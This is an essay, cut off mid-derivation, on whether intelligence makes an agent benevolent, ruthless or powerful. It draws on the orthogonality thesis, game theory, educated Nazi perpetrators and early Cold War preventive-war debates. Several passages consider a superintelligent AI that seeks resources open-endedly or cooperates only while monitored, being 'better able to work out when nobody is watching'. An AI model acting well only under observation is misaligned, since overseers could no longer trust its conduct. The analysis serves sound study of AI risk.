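# Does greater intelligence make an agent benevolent, ruthless or all-powerful?

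## Three assumptions about intelligence, and the terms needed to test them

Whether intelligence makes an agent good is an old question in moral philosophy. In this debate, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, including a person, a firm or a computer program. The question has become practical because companies now build artificial intelligence (AI), and some of them aim to build superintelligence, a mind far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People who try to predict how a superintelligence would treat us, and how much it could do, usually start from what they believe about clever humans. Three beliefs come up most often.

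One assumption is that a much more intelligent agent would be benevolent, because it would understand morality or see that cooperation is in its interest. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a philosophy paper written at Oxford, called this line of argument "surprisingly common" and set out to rebut it. *Solace*, an essay on superintelligence and goodness, still defends it, partly by citing old studies of gifted children. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, however, treats getting a superintelligence to "care" enough about humans not to harm them as an unsolved problem.

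Other people expect the reverse, that a superior mind would treat life as a contest to be won. Many on both sides assume it could do almost anything it wanted. RealClearBooks' *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (2023) criticizes AI safety research for beginning with an imagined agent that had "godlike superpowers". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also links AI to power, but he expects it to give "almost unimaginable power" to humanity.

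Kindness and rivalry concern what an agent wants, while power concerns what it can do. Someone can be right about an agent's goals and badly wrong about its abilities, or the reverse, so we need separate terms for the two and then separate evidence.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Psychologists mostly use "intelligence" to mean a mental skill. In December 1994 the *Wall Street Journal* published *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson that 52 experts signed. It describes intelligence as a very general capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly, and is more than book learning or a knack for tests. On this account, a person could be very intelligent without using that capability.

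Computer scientists often mean something else by intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition that would fit a dog, a person or a chess program equally well. They collected ten definitions by psychologists and found that the common features were an individual dealing with an environment, some notion of success, and an emphasis on learning, which implies that the environment holds surprises. They then defined intelligence as a measure of an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They see no conflict with the experts' statement, because they regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, or of others that humans may not have.

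For most purposes the difference is harmless, but it causes problems in claims about power. Power is the ability to bring about what one wants in the world, including through other people. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, "intelligence gives power" means that the ability to achieve one's goals gives one the ability to achieve one's goals, which is true but uninformative. The definition also has the odd consequence that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, as Patel (2026) pointed out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*.

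Legg and Hutter partly answer this by defining intelligence over a "wide range" of environments. A dictator succeeds in one environment, with a state and a secret police around him, and might do poorly if he had to start again elsewhere. They also remark that if intelligence were measured by results such as survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. But even averaged over many environments, the claim that intelligence brings power is circular, because it amounts to "agents that succeed in most settings succeed in most settings". To test the claim, we have to first measure skill at reasoning, learning and problem-solving separately from success, and then check whether success follows, which it might not.

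The answer is probably complicated, partly because much power depends on other people. The online essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* borrows a fantasy novel's distinction between inherent power, which is part of a person, and granted power, which other people give or lend her. A general's command of an army is granted power. Her intelligence may have helped her get the post, but it isn't enough to keep the army under her control if the soldiers stop obeying.

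Authors who write about superintelligence use "intelligence" in different senses. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is close to the psychologists' sense. Armstrong says his test is whether an agent achieves its goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument for AI catastrophe uses the word in two senses. The premise that humans would lose control of a superintelligence needs "general intelligence", they argue, while the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, needs only the "instrumental" kind. If they are right, the two premises can't be combined to support the conclusion, because they are about different kinds of intelligence.

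### Final goals, instrumental goals and benevolence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Almost everyone in a modern society has reason to file one, since not filing causes trouble that interferes with nearly everything else, but we wouldn't say the typical taxpayer wants to file for its own sake. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most humans seem to value their own survival for its own sake. An artificial agent might not, but it could still protect itself because it can't finish its task if it no longer exists.

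Benevolence, in the strict sense, means caring about the welfare of others as a final goal, for its own sake. Treating others well for one's own benefit is different, even if the behaviour looks identical for years. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once it no longer served the AI's purposes. Some writers use the word benevolence for both motives. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which the researcher Joshua Fox contrasted an "axiomatic" kind with "instrumental benevolence", which depends on the capacity of others to monitor, punish and reward. What Fox called instrumental benevolence is prudence. To tell the two apart, an observer has to see how the agent treats others when good treatment brings it no benefit, because there is no audience, no second meeting and no chance of revenge.

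*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) lists three routes by which intelligence might lead to better conduct. An agent might find individual kind acts useful, find it useful to have a lasting kind disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman judge all three insufficient, or unlikely to come about in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers arrange for it. The second route is hard to classify, because an agent could adopt a disposition for its usefulness and then hold it as a final goal. Bostrom describes how an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it might, out of self-interest, rewrite itself so that keeping its promises becomes a final goal, and let others check the change. Afterwards the agent keeps its word even when that sets back its other goals. By the strict definition it now values promise-keeping for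 its own sake, and the same could in principle hold for the welfare of others.

It also matters whose welfare an agent cares about. The philosopher David Pearce, who writes about animal suffering, doubts that a mind able to take every creature's perspective would side with humans in particular. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), he finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" around in their present form. So a benevolent agent could still be bad for people who eat meat.

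### The prisoner's dilemma and the zero-sum game

A situation is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses. Poker among friends is an example, because players win only what others lose. In a non-zero-sum situation, both sides can gain or both can lose. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about a prosecutor who offers each of two accomplices freedom for testifying against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a friendlier version. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each would most like to have both caps. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap without knowing what the other will do. Handing it over is called cooperating, and keeping it is called defecting.

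The following payoffs have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, and so does Column, so two players who each choose what is best for themselves get 1 each when they could have had 3. The same result follows from any payoffs that rank a lone defector highest, then mutual cooperators, then mutual defectors, then a lone cooperator (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0). The game is non-zero-sum because the players' combined payoff varies with their choices. It is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. In a zero-sum game the total would be the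 same for every outcome, so the players could not both gain by cooperating.

The payoffs also let us define selfish, benevolent and rivalrous players more exactly. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars, and a player values each outcome at her own dollars plus *w* times the other player's. With *w* = 0 she is selfish, and she defects. With *w* = 1 she cares about his dollar as much as her own. Cooperating is then worth 6 to her against 5 for defecting if he cooperates, and 5 against 2 if he defects, so she cooperates even in a single anonymous round. She cooperates whatever he does once *w* is above 2/3, because 3 + 3*w* then exceeds 5. With *w* = −1 she cares only about how far she comes out ahead. If both players are like that, the dilemma becomes a zero-sum game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, and a lone defector gains 5 while the victim loses 5.

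Strictly speaking, these are three different games, because game theorists use payoffs to represent everything a player cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that payoffs need not represent self-interest, and that players who rationally pursue any goals can all end up worse off. For example, two saints devoted to different causes can face a prisoner's dilemma.

The three players do the same arithmetic, and they may all do it perfectly. Intelligence is their skill at the arithmetic, while *w* reflects what they want. The dispute over benevolence and ruthlessness is largely about whether getting better at the arithmetic also changes *w*, and in which direction.

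A zero-sum outlook is the belief or habit of treating situations as zero-sum, whether or not they are. A selfish player who looks at the table above and concludes that Column's gain must be her loss has misread it, and more intelligence ought to make such mistakes rarer. A player with *w* = −1 has made no mistake, because she wants to win. Anyone who expects superior minds to be ruthless therefore has to explain where the ruthlessness comes from, since clear thinking alone would remove some of it. An article in Skeptic magazine offers an explanation that requires neither error nor spite. It argues that designers find it hard to specify goals that are not open-ended, and that a capable machine would rank acquiring resources highly because they are limited and help with nearly any open-ended goal. This is a serious reason to expect conflict but a weaker reason to expect a zero-sum world, because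 two parties who fight over a mine can wreck it and both end up with less than if they had shared.

### Three readings of "implies"

"Intelligence implies benevolence" can mean that an intelligent agent must, as a matter of logic, be benevolent, that more intelligent agents tend to be more benevolent, or that intelligent agents have incentives to act benevolently. Different evidence counts against each version.

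Read as a necessity, the sentence means that a highly intelligent agent without benevolence is as impossible as a four-sided triangle. Armstrong cites a claim of this type by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that every agent must, by virtue of being an agent, respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. One counterexample would refute a claim that strong, and it need only be possible. Pearce concedes that there is "nothing obviously incoherent about a malevolent God", though there could still be a contradiction that nobody has noticed. Real people are better evidence, since whatever exists is possible. Armstrong's survey of famous scientists includes the humanitarian Darwin, the "vindictive" Newton and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with mail bombs.

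Someone defending the claim that intelligence makes an agent benevolent can respond in two ways. She can say it applies only to intelligence above any human's, which protects it from human counterexamples but also removes whatever support it drew from kind and clever people. Or she can count moral insight as part of intelligence, so that a cruel genius was never truly intelligent. Benevolence then follows from intelligence by definition, as power did earlier, and the claim no longer predicts anything about a machine that merely solves problems well.

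Most people who think intelligence and goodness go together probably mean that they tend to. *Solace* cites the psychologist Lewis Terman, who reported in 1925 on more than 1,500 gifted children and found that the nine-year-olds among them scored like typical fourteen-year-olds on tests of trustworthiness and moral stability. A single counterexample, such as a murderer with a doctorate, doesn't refute that finding. A representative sample that showed no link would count against it, as would a comparison of children from similar homes in which the link disappeared. Bright children may also score higher on such tests because they are quicker to guess which answers the adults want.

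A tendency found in one population may also not hold in another. Bostrom pictures human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, so we can learn little about machines from a correlation among schoolchildren. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that some writers on AI risk make an error in the other direction, showing that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then carrying on as though they had shown it to be likely. Bostrom and Armstrong are both more careful. Bostrom limits his claim to what is logically possible, and Armstrong points out that particular teams will build the first human-level AIs by particular methods, which will probably reach only a narrow part of the range of possible goals. People have to test those systems to find out how they tend to behave.

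The incentive reading says that under certain conditions, an agent that reasons well will treat others decently, whatever it wants. Neither a list of cruel geniuses nor a survey of schoolchildren can settle this, because the conditions may have been missing for the geniuses and present for the schoolchildren. To refute theincentive reading, a critic has to show that defecting is still in the agent's interest when the conditions hold, which can sometimes be done by calculation alone. The unconditional claim, that cooperating is always in an agent's interest, is false, as the table above shows for a single round. A critic can also accept the conditional claim but deny that the conditions are met, as Fox did when he doubted that humans could monitor and punish a superintelligence. Intelligence may even undermine these conditions, since an agent clever enough to see that honesty is in its interest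 when observed is also better able to work out when nobody is watching.

The beliefs about ruthlessness and power can be split in the same way, into claims about what intelligence necessarily does and claims about what it usually does. One generous genius is enough to refute the claim that intelligence necessarily makes an agent ruthless, and one genius without power is enough to refute the claim that it necessarily makes an agent powerful, but neither example shows what usually happens.

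## Educated perpetrators of mass murder, 1933–1979

If intelligence necessarily made people benevolent, no highly intelligent person would help run a campaign of mass murder. Few mass murderers have taken an intelligence test, but 21 leaders of Nazi Germany took one in prison at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried them in 1945 and 1946. Gustave Gilbert, the prison psychologist, gave them a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue, an American test for adults.

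Famous Trials, a website on historic court cases, lists all 21 scores. The lowest is 106, for Julius Streicher, who edited the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The highest is 143, for Hjalmar Schacht, who had been president of the central bank and economics minister. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, scored 138. The average is 128, against 100 for the general population. The test compares each person with others of the same age, which helped the older men. Schacht, at 68, needed fewer correct answers for his 143 than Albert Speer, the 40-year-old armaments minister, would have.

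Schacht is a poor example of an evil genius. He had supported Hitler's appointment as chancellor and helped to finance rearmament, but the regime imprisoned him for about ten months from July 1944, partly in concentration camps, on suspicion of plotting against Hitler. The Nuremberg tribunal acquitted him, and although a German court later convicted him, he was free again by 1950. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who scored 141, is a better example. He ran the occupied Netherlands and suppressed all opposition, and the Allies hanged him. In *Anatomy of Malice*, a lecture on the Nuremberg prisoners, the psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale (2013) put the number of Dutch Jews killed in the war at 100,000.

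The scores look like this when we group them by verdict.

| Verdict at Nuremberg | Defendants | Average IQ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquitted | 3 | 136 | 130–143 |
| Prison | 7 | 128 | 120–138 |
| Death | 11 | 126 | 106–141 |

These averages are weak evidence that the cleverer defendants had behaved better. Two men, Streicher and the security police chief Ernst Kaltenbrunner, account for the low average in the bottom row, which rises to 129 without them. Only three defendants were acquitted, and a clever defendant may be better at defending himself.

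Gilbert and the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley were more interested in finding a mental disorder that the prisoners shared. They showed the prisoners inkblots and asked what they saw, a method that many psychologists then trusted. According to Jewish Review of Books' *Psychology at Nuremberg*, Gilbert took Göring's answers as a sign of average intelligence, which seems inconsistent with his IQ score of 138. In the 1970s the inkblot expert Molly Harrower mixed the Nazis' answers with those of Unitarian ministers and psychiatric outpatients, and the ten specialists she asked to pick out the Nazis couldn't do it.

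The intelligence scores have weaknesses too. The prisoners were demoralized and on trial for their lives, and the men who tested them had other duties, such as advising the prosecution. These weaknesses hardly matter to whether high intelligence necessarily makes a person benevolent, because even if every score were ten points too high, Seyss-Inquart's corrected score would be 131.

### The men who organized the killing

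Most of the people who planned the Holocaust never took an intelligence test, so we have to use their education as a rough substitute. On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior officials met in a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Jasch and Kreutzmüller report in *The Participants*, a collection of the men's biographies, that ten of the fifteen had been to university and eight held doctorates. They add that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is now, and that law degrees were common among top civil servants then, as they still are. Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, who also attended the meeting, had not finished secondary school.

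The historian Mark Roseman suggested in Times Higher Education's *Next on the agenda* (2002) that the educated men at the table acted more from conviction than from careerism. Six of the eight with doctorates had either joined the Nazi Party early or had close contact with it well before 1933, when membership became useful, and the other two had long been active in ethnic-nationalist politics. Jasch and Kreutzmüller are more inclined to see opportunism. They count Josef Bühler, Georg Leibbrandt and Eberhard Schöngarth, all of whom had doctorates, among those who joined the party only once its power was secure. The two accounts are compatible if some of these men sympathized with the party for years before joining.

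Roseman also points out that German students in the 1920s took up radical, antisemitic nationalism far more readily than society as a whole. A young man who went to university then was therefore more likely to meet these ideas among his friends, and education may have made some future perpetrators worse.

The same pattern appears in the Reich Security Main Office, the headquarters of the secret police and the SS security service, which organized much of the genocide. The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 of its leaders. In *Knowing No Limits*, a review of Wildt's book, Arndt (2007) reports that two-thirds had attended university and that 50 percent received doctorates. *RSHA's Role in Holocaust Examined in Historian's Monograph*, the Jewish Link's review of a shorter work by Wildt, puts the share with doctorates at one third. The two figures agree if Arndt's 50 percent refers only to the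 graduates, since half of two-thirds is one third. Either way, these men had far more schooling than the average German. Most were social climbers, better educated than their parents, and more than a fifth had studied subjects such as literature, history or theology.

Someone who believes that intelligence leads to goodness could reply that these men mistakenly believed that Jews and communists were conspiring to destroy Germany, and that a better thinker would have seen through this. The reply has some merit, because the conspiracy didn't exist, but the men were intelligent enough to check and chose not to. Arndt describes a culture in which scepticism and academic distance were thought to harm the cause, and quotes a warning by the office's chief, Reinhard Heydrich, that history would not forgive them for being "too objective and too humane". The reply therefore depends on the further assumption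 that an intelligent agent will use its intelligence to question its own convictions. It also doesn't fit Göring, who told his captors that he had joined the party because it was revolutionary and that the ideology had not attracted him.

Some of the educated men also killed people themselves or were present at the killings. The Einsatzgruppen were mobile SS and police units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union in 1941 and shot Jews, communists, Roma and disabled people. About 3,000 men served in the four units, and with thousands of reinforcements they murdered about a million Jews, according to Earl's *The Nuremberg SS-Einsatzgruppen Trial, 1945-1958*. American prosecutors indicted 24 Einsatzgruppen officers in 1947 and tried 22. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the tribunal found 20 guilty on all three counts: crimes against humanity, war crimes and membership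 of criminal organizations.

In their judgment, which the history website PHDN reproduces, the judges listed eight lawyers, a university professor, a dentist, an art expert, an opera singer and a former clergyman among the defendants. They remarked that academic titles constantly came up in the discussion of enormous atrocities, and that lack of formal education could not have led these men astray. The professor, Franz Six, took a doctorate at Heidelberg in 1934 and held a chair at Königsberg by 1938, according to the trial transcript kept by Harvard Law School Library. Another defendant, Walter Blume, had a doctorate in law from Erlangen and commanded one of the killing squads.

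### Why these biographies cannot measure a tendency

The people described here were leaders, and leaders in almost any modern state are better educated than the people they govern, so these cases are weak evidence that education or intelligence makes people more dangerous. Yad Vashem's *Remarks on Premeditation and Blind Hatred*, another review of Wildt's book, calls his subjects "a selected elite". We would also find many people with doctorates in the German railway ministry.

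Suppose a government has 1,000 senior officials, 700 of them graduates, and chooses 100 by lot to run a murder campaign. About 70 of the 100 will be graduates, although education had no influence on who took part. Now suppose that education makes people better, so that a graduate is half as likely to take part as a colleague without a degree. About 54 of every 100 participants will still be graduates. We should therefore expect a high share of graduates among the perpetrators whether education improves people, corrupts them or leaves them unchanged.

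To measure the effect, we would need to compare the schooling of officials who took part with that of officials of the same rank who refused or resigned. Trial records are a poor source for this comparison. In *From Weimar to Nuremberg*, a thesis on the 22 Einsatzgruppen officers who were tried, Taylor (2006) notes that about 480 officers served in the units at any one time, so the trial covered fewer than one in twenty. The Americans chose defendants from the men they held and had evidence against. They may also have preferred senior men, who tend to be better educated.

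In larger groups of perpetrators, other traits stand out. The Wilson Quarterly's *'Ordinary' Mass Murderers?* reports that the sociologist Michael Mann collected the biographies of 1,581 presumed German war criminals. Leaving aside the roughly 10 percent who were women, late recruits from abroad or Sudeten Germans, most had some earlier Nazi record. Ethnic German refugees from territories lost after the First World War were heavily over-represented. Of the 22 officers in Taylor's thesis, 14 had likewise joined the Nazi Party before Hitler came to power. The thesis describes Reserve Police Battalion 101, whose mostly middle-aged, working-class men had little education and also shot Jewish civilians in occupied Poland.

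### The physicians

Figures for doctors are more useful for judging a tendency, because they cover a whole profession, most of whose members never held high office. *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech and colleagues, 2023) is a report by 20 experts on medicine under the Nazis. Between 50 and 65 percent of non-Jewish German doctors had joined the Nazi Party by 1945, a much higher share than in any other academic profession, according to the news agency AFP's summary of the report, *Health professionals played 'central role' in Nazi crimes* (2023). An older estimate was about 49 percent. Earl puts total party membership at the end of the war at 8 million, or roughly one German in ten, counting children. Most doctors were middle-class men, so the gap would shrink if we compared them with similar men in other jobs, but it probably wouldn't disappear, because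 doctors joined at a much higher rate than members of other academic professions.

Many of these doctors took part in the regime's crimes. The commission attributes at least 230,000 deaths, including those of 7,000 to 10,000 children, to the regime's eugenics and "euthanasia" programmes. Doctors also forcibly sterilized more than 300,000 people.

Membership in a ruling party is still a poor measure of what someone values. *Why did so many German doctors join the Nazi Party early?* (2012) suggests several motives, including conformity, money worries and belief in eugenics. It also dates the rush to join to the Weimar Republic, before Hitler took power. That is hard to reconcile with figures that count everyone who joined up to 1945. The timing matters because a doctor who joined in 1930 probably believed in the cause, while one who joined in 1937 may have wanted a promotion.

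Joining the Nazi Party was not compulsory, at least in some posts. *Historical analysis of the directors of university institutes of pharmacology* found proof of membership for 63 percent of the directors who served under the Nazis. The true figure is probably higher, because officials destroyed many party files at the end of the war. But two directors, Konrad Schübel in Erlangen and Wolfgang Heubner in Berlin, demonstrably never joined, and both kept their jobs from 1933 to 1945. Their colleagues could presumably have taken the same risk.

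German doctors had passed difficult examinations, and they joined the Nazi Party at several times the national rate. In their case, membership of a learned profession was not associated with resistance to Nazism. Evidence from one country and period doesn't show what happens in general, and it can't separate the effect of intelligence from that of class or ambition. But it counts against the idea that clever people reliably recognize a moral catastrophe when their own profession is taking part in it.

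### Was the war a test of the orthogonality thesis?

In his 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws a much more hopeful lesson from the same events. He calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test" of the orthogonality thesis, which he rejects in practice, though he grants that exceptions are possible. In his view the more moral side won, partly because its morality attracted smarter and more thoughtful people. He lists physicists and mathematicians who worked for the Allies, such as Fermi, von Neumann and Turing. He admits that some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but thinks they were mostly "mediocrities" who resented better colleagues, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions.

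The physicians' figures are hard to reconcile with this account, because half or more of a country's doctors are unlikely to be second-rate. Aaronson could answer that he means the very best minds, which would exclude a typical doctor, but some Nazis were at that level too. Philipp Lenard won the 1905 Nobel Prize in Physics and Johannes Stark won the 1919 prize. Both publicly supported Hitler in 1924, nine years before he came to power, and later campaigned for a "German physics" that excluded Einstein's theories. They fit Aaronson's description in that resentment of Einstein seems to have been a large part of their motive, but Nobel Prize winners are unlikely to be mediocre.

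A bigger difficulty is how so many scientists came to be on the Allied side. In April 1933 the new government passed a law on the civil service, which in Germany included the universities. *The Medical Professional Elimination Program* explains that the law required the dismissal of officials whose ancestry was not "Aryan" enough or whose politics were suspect. According to Holistic Primary Care's account of the Lancet report, nearly 20 percent of academics lost their jobs at once, 80 percent of them because they were Jews and the rest as enemies of the regime.

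Only the smaller group provides much evidence about the link between intelligence and moral judgement. A Jewish physicist would have lost his post regardless of his views on Nazism. The law is also a simpler explanation for the mediocrity that Aaronson sees. If a state dismisses many of its best professors because of their grandparents, those who remain will be weaker on average, whatever the relation between talent and decency.

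Aaronson draws his list of thinkers from the Western Allies, but they did not win the war alone. The German army suffered most of its losses in the Soviet Union, their ally, where Stalin had killed and imprisoned people on an enormous scale, including many scientists. Factories, oil and manpower also had a great deal to do with the result. A single war whose outcome had so many causes can't test a general claim about intelligence.

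A more modest version of Aaronson's argument holds. Persecution weakens a government by driving talented people to the enemy, and some of the refugees did help to build the atomic bomb. A ruler who thought clearly about winning would have had a selfish reason to leave his physicists alone. But this is a claim about what benefits a government under certain conditions, and the German government ignored that benefit for twelve years.

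### Cambodia

Aaronson names Pol Pot among the tyrants who feared intellect and sent intellectuals to work in the fields. Pol Pot led the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, when well over a million people died from execution, hunger and overwork. The regime closed schools and killed teachers. Yet several of its leaders had studied in Paris in the 1950s, including Pol Pot and the foreign minister, Ieng Sary. Khieu Samphan, the head of state, had earned a doctorate in economics there in 1959.

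Study abroad is weak evidence of intelligence, and Pol Pot lost his scholarship after failing his examinations. Khieu Samphan's doctorate is better evidence. But looking only at Cambodia's leaders would be misleading, because there were far more educated people among the victims than among the leaders. Similarly, in Poland in 1939, the Einsatzgruppen, under leaders with doctorates, began by killing the country's educated elite.

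### What education added

The men of Battalion 101 needed little education to shoot people, but murdering millions across a continent was partly an administrative job, for which educated people were useful. At Wannsee, Heydrich's office presented a list of 11 million Jews, country by country, and the meeting took perhaps 90 minutes. Heydrich then asked the ministries to name specialists for follow-up meetings, which dealt with matters such as forced sterilization, compulsory divorce for mixed couples and the treatment of people with both Jewish and non-Jewish ancestors. Jasch and Kreutzmüller describe a genocide run like a standard administrative procedure, in which each official could think of himself as one link in a chain and leave the responsibility to others.

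Between 1939 and 1941, doctors and their colleagues worked out how to kill tens of thousands of psychiatric patients with gas, and the regime later applied these methods in the extermination camps in Poland. Officers in the field solved practical problems too. Otto Ohlendorf, who led one of the four Einsatzgruppen, had his men fire together from a distance so that no one had to feel individually responsible. These men's intelligence made the killing larger and smoother than it would otherwise have been.

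None of these perpetrators could have committed mass murder as private citizens. In December 1941 the army asked the leader of one killing squad to murder several thousand Jews and Roma at Simferopol, in Crimea, before Christmas. His only objection was that he lacked the men and equipment. The army quartermaster gave him soldiers, trucks, guns and ammunition, and the victims were dead by Christmas, according to the judgment in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 9*. The judges wrote that Hitler, too, needed willing collaborators, without whom his "capabilities for harm would have been nil".

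Wildt's study followed the leaders of the Security Main Office past 1945. Most of them escaped trial and returned to ordinary careers. Hans Rössner, who had a degree in German studies and had run the office's department for culture and art, became director of publishing at a leading Munich firm. There he published the Jewish philosopher Hannah Arendt. He treated her with great deference but kept trying to remove references to Jewishness from her books. She never learned about his past. According to Arndt, Wildt does not think that such men had become democrats. They were as clever as before and had probably kept many of their beliefs, but they no longer had an institution that would let them act on those beliefs.

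## Game theory from 1944: when it pays a selfish reasoner to cooperate

Hans Rössner also had a good job to protect after the war, which gave him a selfish reason to behave well. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, lets us work out when such reasons are strong enough.

Game theory took shape in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Its most complete results were about two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two people each show one side of a coin, and one wins a dollar from the other if the sides match but loses a dollar if they differ. An opponent who notices that a player favours heads can exploit her, but if she picks heads or tails at random with equal probability, she breaks even on average whatever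 he does. Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a solution like this. Each player can guarantee herself a certain average result, and a good enough opponent can keep her from doing better. The players have nothing to negotiate about, so greater intelligence makes a player harder to beat but never gives her a reason to help her opponent.

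Games in which both sides can gain were harder. In January 1950 two mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, ran an experiment on one at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) describes how two of their colleagues played the game 100 times for pennies. The payoffs were unequal, but they had the structure of what the mathematician Albert Tucker soon named the prisoner's dilemma. If both men had always defected, one would have earned nothing and the other 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar, respectively. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents.

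Theory had predicted constant defection, because that was the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by departing alone. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, suggested that people tend to split the difference instead. John Nash, who had devised the equilibrium, thought the experiment was a poor test of it. He wrote that the men had played one long game, in which each could react to what the other had done, rather than 100 separate games. If nobody knows when such a game will end, it is also an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Nash was surprised that the two had earned so little. He wrote that "one would have thought them more rational," by which he meant more cooperative.

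### Two brilliant men and the atomic bomb

In the same years, von Neumann was arguing that the United States should attack the Soviet Union. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" he reportedly said. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, traces the remark to an article *Life* magazine ran when von Neumann died. The quote is therefore second-hand, but historians of the subject don't seriously dispute that he held the view.

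They do disagree about how von Neumann reached that view. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, thinks von Neumann saw the standoff as a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries would play only once, because a nuclear war would leave little to play for afterwards. In a single round, attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, replies that there is hardly any evidence for this reading, and cites the writer William Poundstone, who found it more plausible that von Neumann had a zero-sum game in mind. Zagare adds that moving first brings no advantage in a prisoner's dilemma, so the dilemma can't explain von Neumann's hurry.

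If Poundstone is right, von Neumann made a mistake by the standards of his own theory, because a war in which both countries lose their cities isn't zero-sum. But he may not have needed game theory to reach his conclusion. Anyone who is certain that a war is coming, and that the enemy is getting stronger, will want to fight it early. That reasoning is weak because it depends on being certain of the war, which never came.

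Field shows that many American officials and officers shared von Neumann's support for striking first, and that Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both considered it seriously, though neither would approve an unprovoked surprise attack. So we can't conclude from von Neumann's case that brilliance makes people more warlike, though it plainly didn't make him less so.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had opposed the First World War, and after the Second he wanted a world government that would control atomic weapons. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) follows his statements year by year. In September 1945 Russell wrote in a letter that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. In December 1947 he told a London audience that a Western alliance should invite the Soviet Union to join and go to war if it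 refused, though he was inclined to think it would give in. But in May 1948 he wrote privately to an American correspondent, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

That November Russell spoke at Westminster School. Asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, he said that if Russia persisted in its aggressive policy there were three possibilities: war before the Russians had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two was clear to him. Nigel Lawson, a pupil in the audience who later became chancellor, remembered the talk half a century later as a plain call for a nuclear attack. Blitz objects that this leaves out Russell's condition about Russian policy and the outcome he liked best, in which Western strength persuaded the Russians to agree to controls without a war. On this account Russell proposed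 a threat to prevent a war. Perkins calls the same policy a conditional form of preventive war, and said in a later reply that he and Blitz essentially agreed about what Russell had advocated and differed over what to call it. Russell did mean the threat, and told an interviewer in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

In a 1948 article, which Blitz summarizes, Russell listed six possible futures, judged how likely each was and ranked them by how good they would be. He ranked a stable division of the world into two blocs first but thought it unlikely, and he expected a war. He also thought Russia was very unlikely to return to capitalism. The division lasted for four decades without a war between the blocs, and then Soviet communism collapsed. Russell had ranked the outcomes sensibly but got the probabilities badly wrong. He also never engaged with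 the American diplomat George Kennan, who had warned in 1947 that open threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down even when it was in their interest.

### How a shared future changes the sums

Nash's observation about long games can be stated as a precise condition. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the victim gets 0. The continuation probability, δ (delta), is the chance after each round that there will be another. Both players follow Nash's rule, so a single defection ends cooperation for good.

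A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 now, 3 more if there is a second round, which has probability δ, 3 more if there is a third, which has probability δ², and so on. She can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If she defects now she gets 5, and then 1 in each later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

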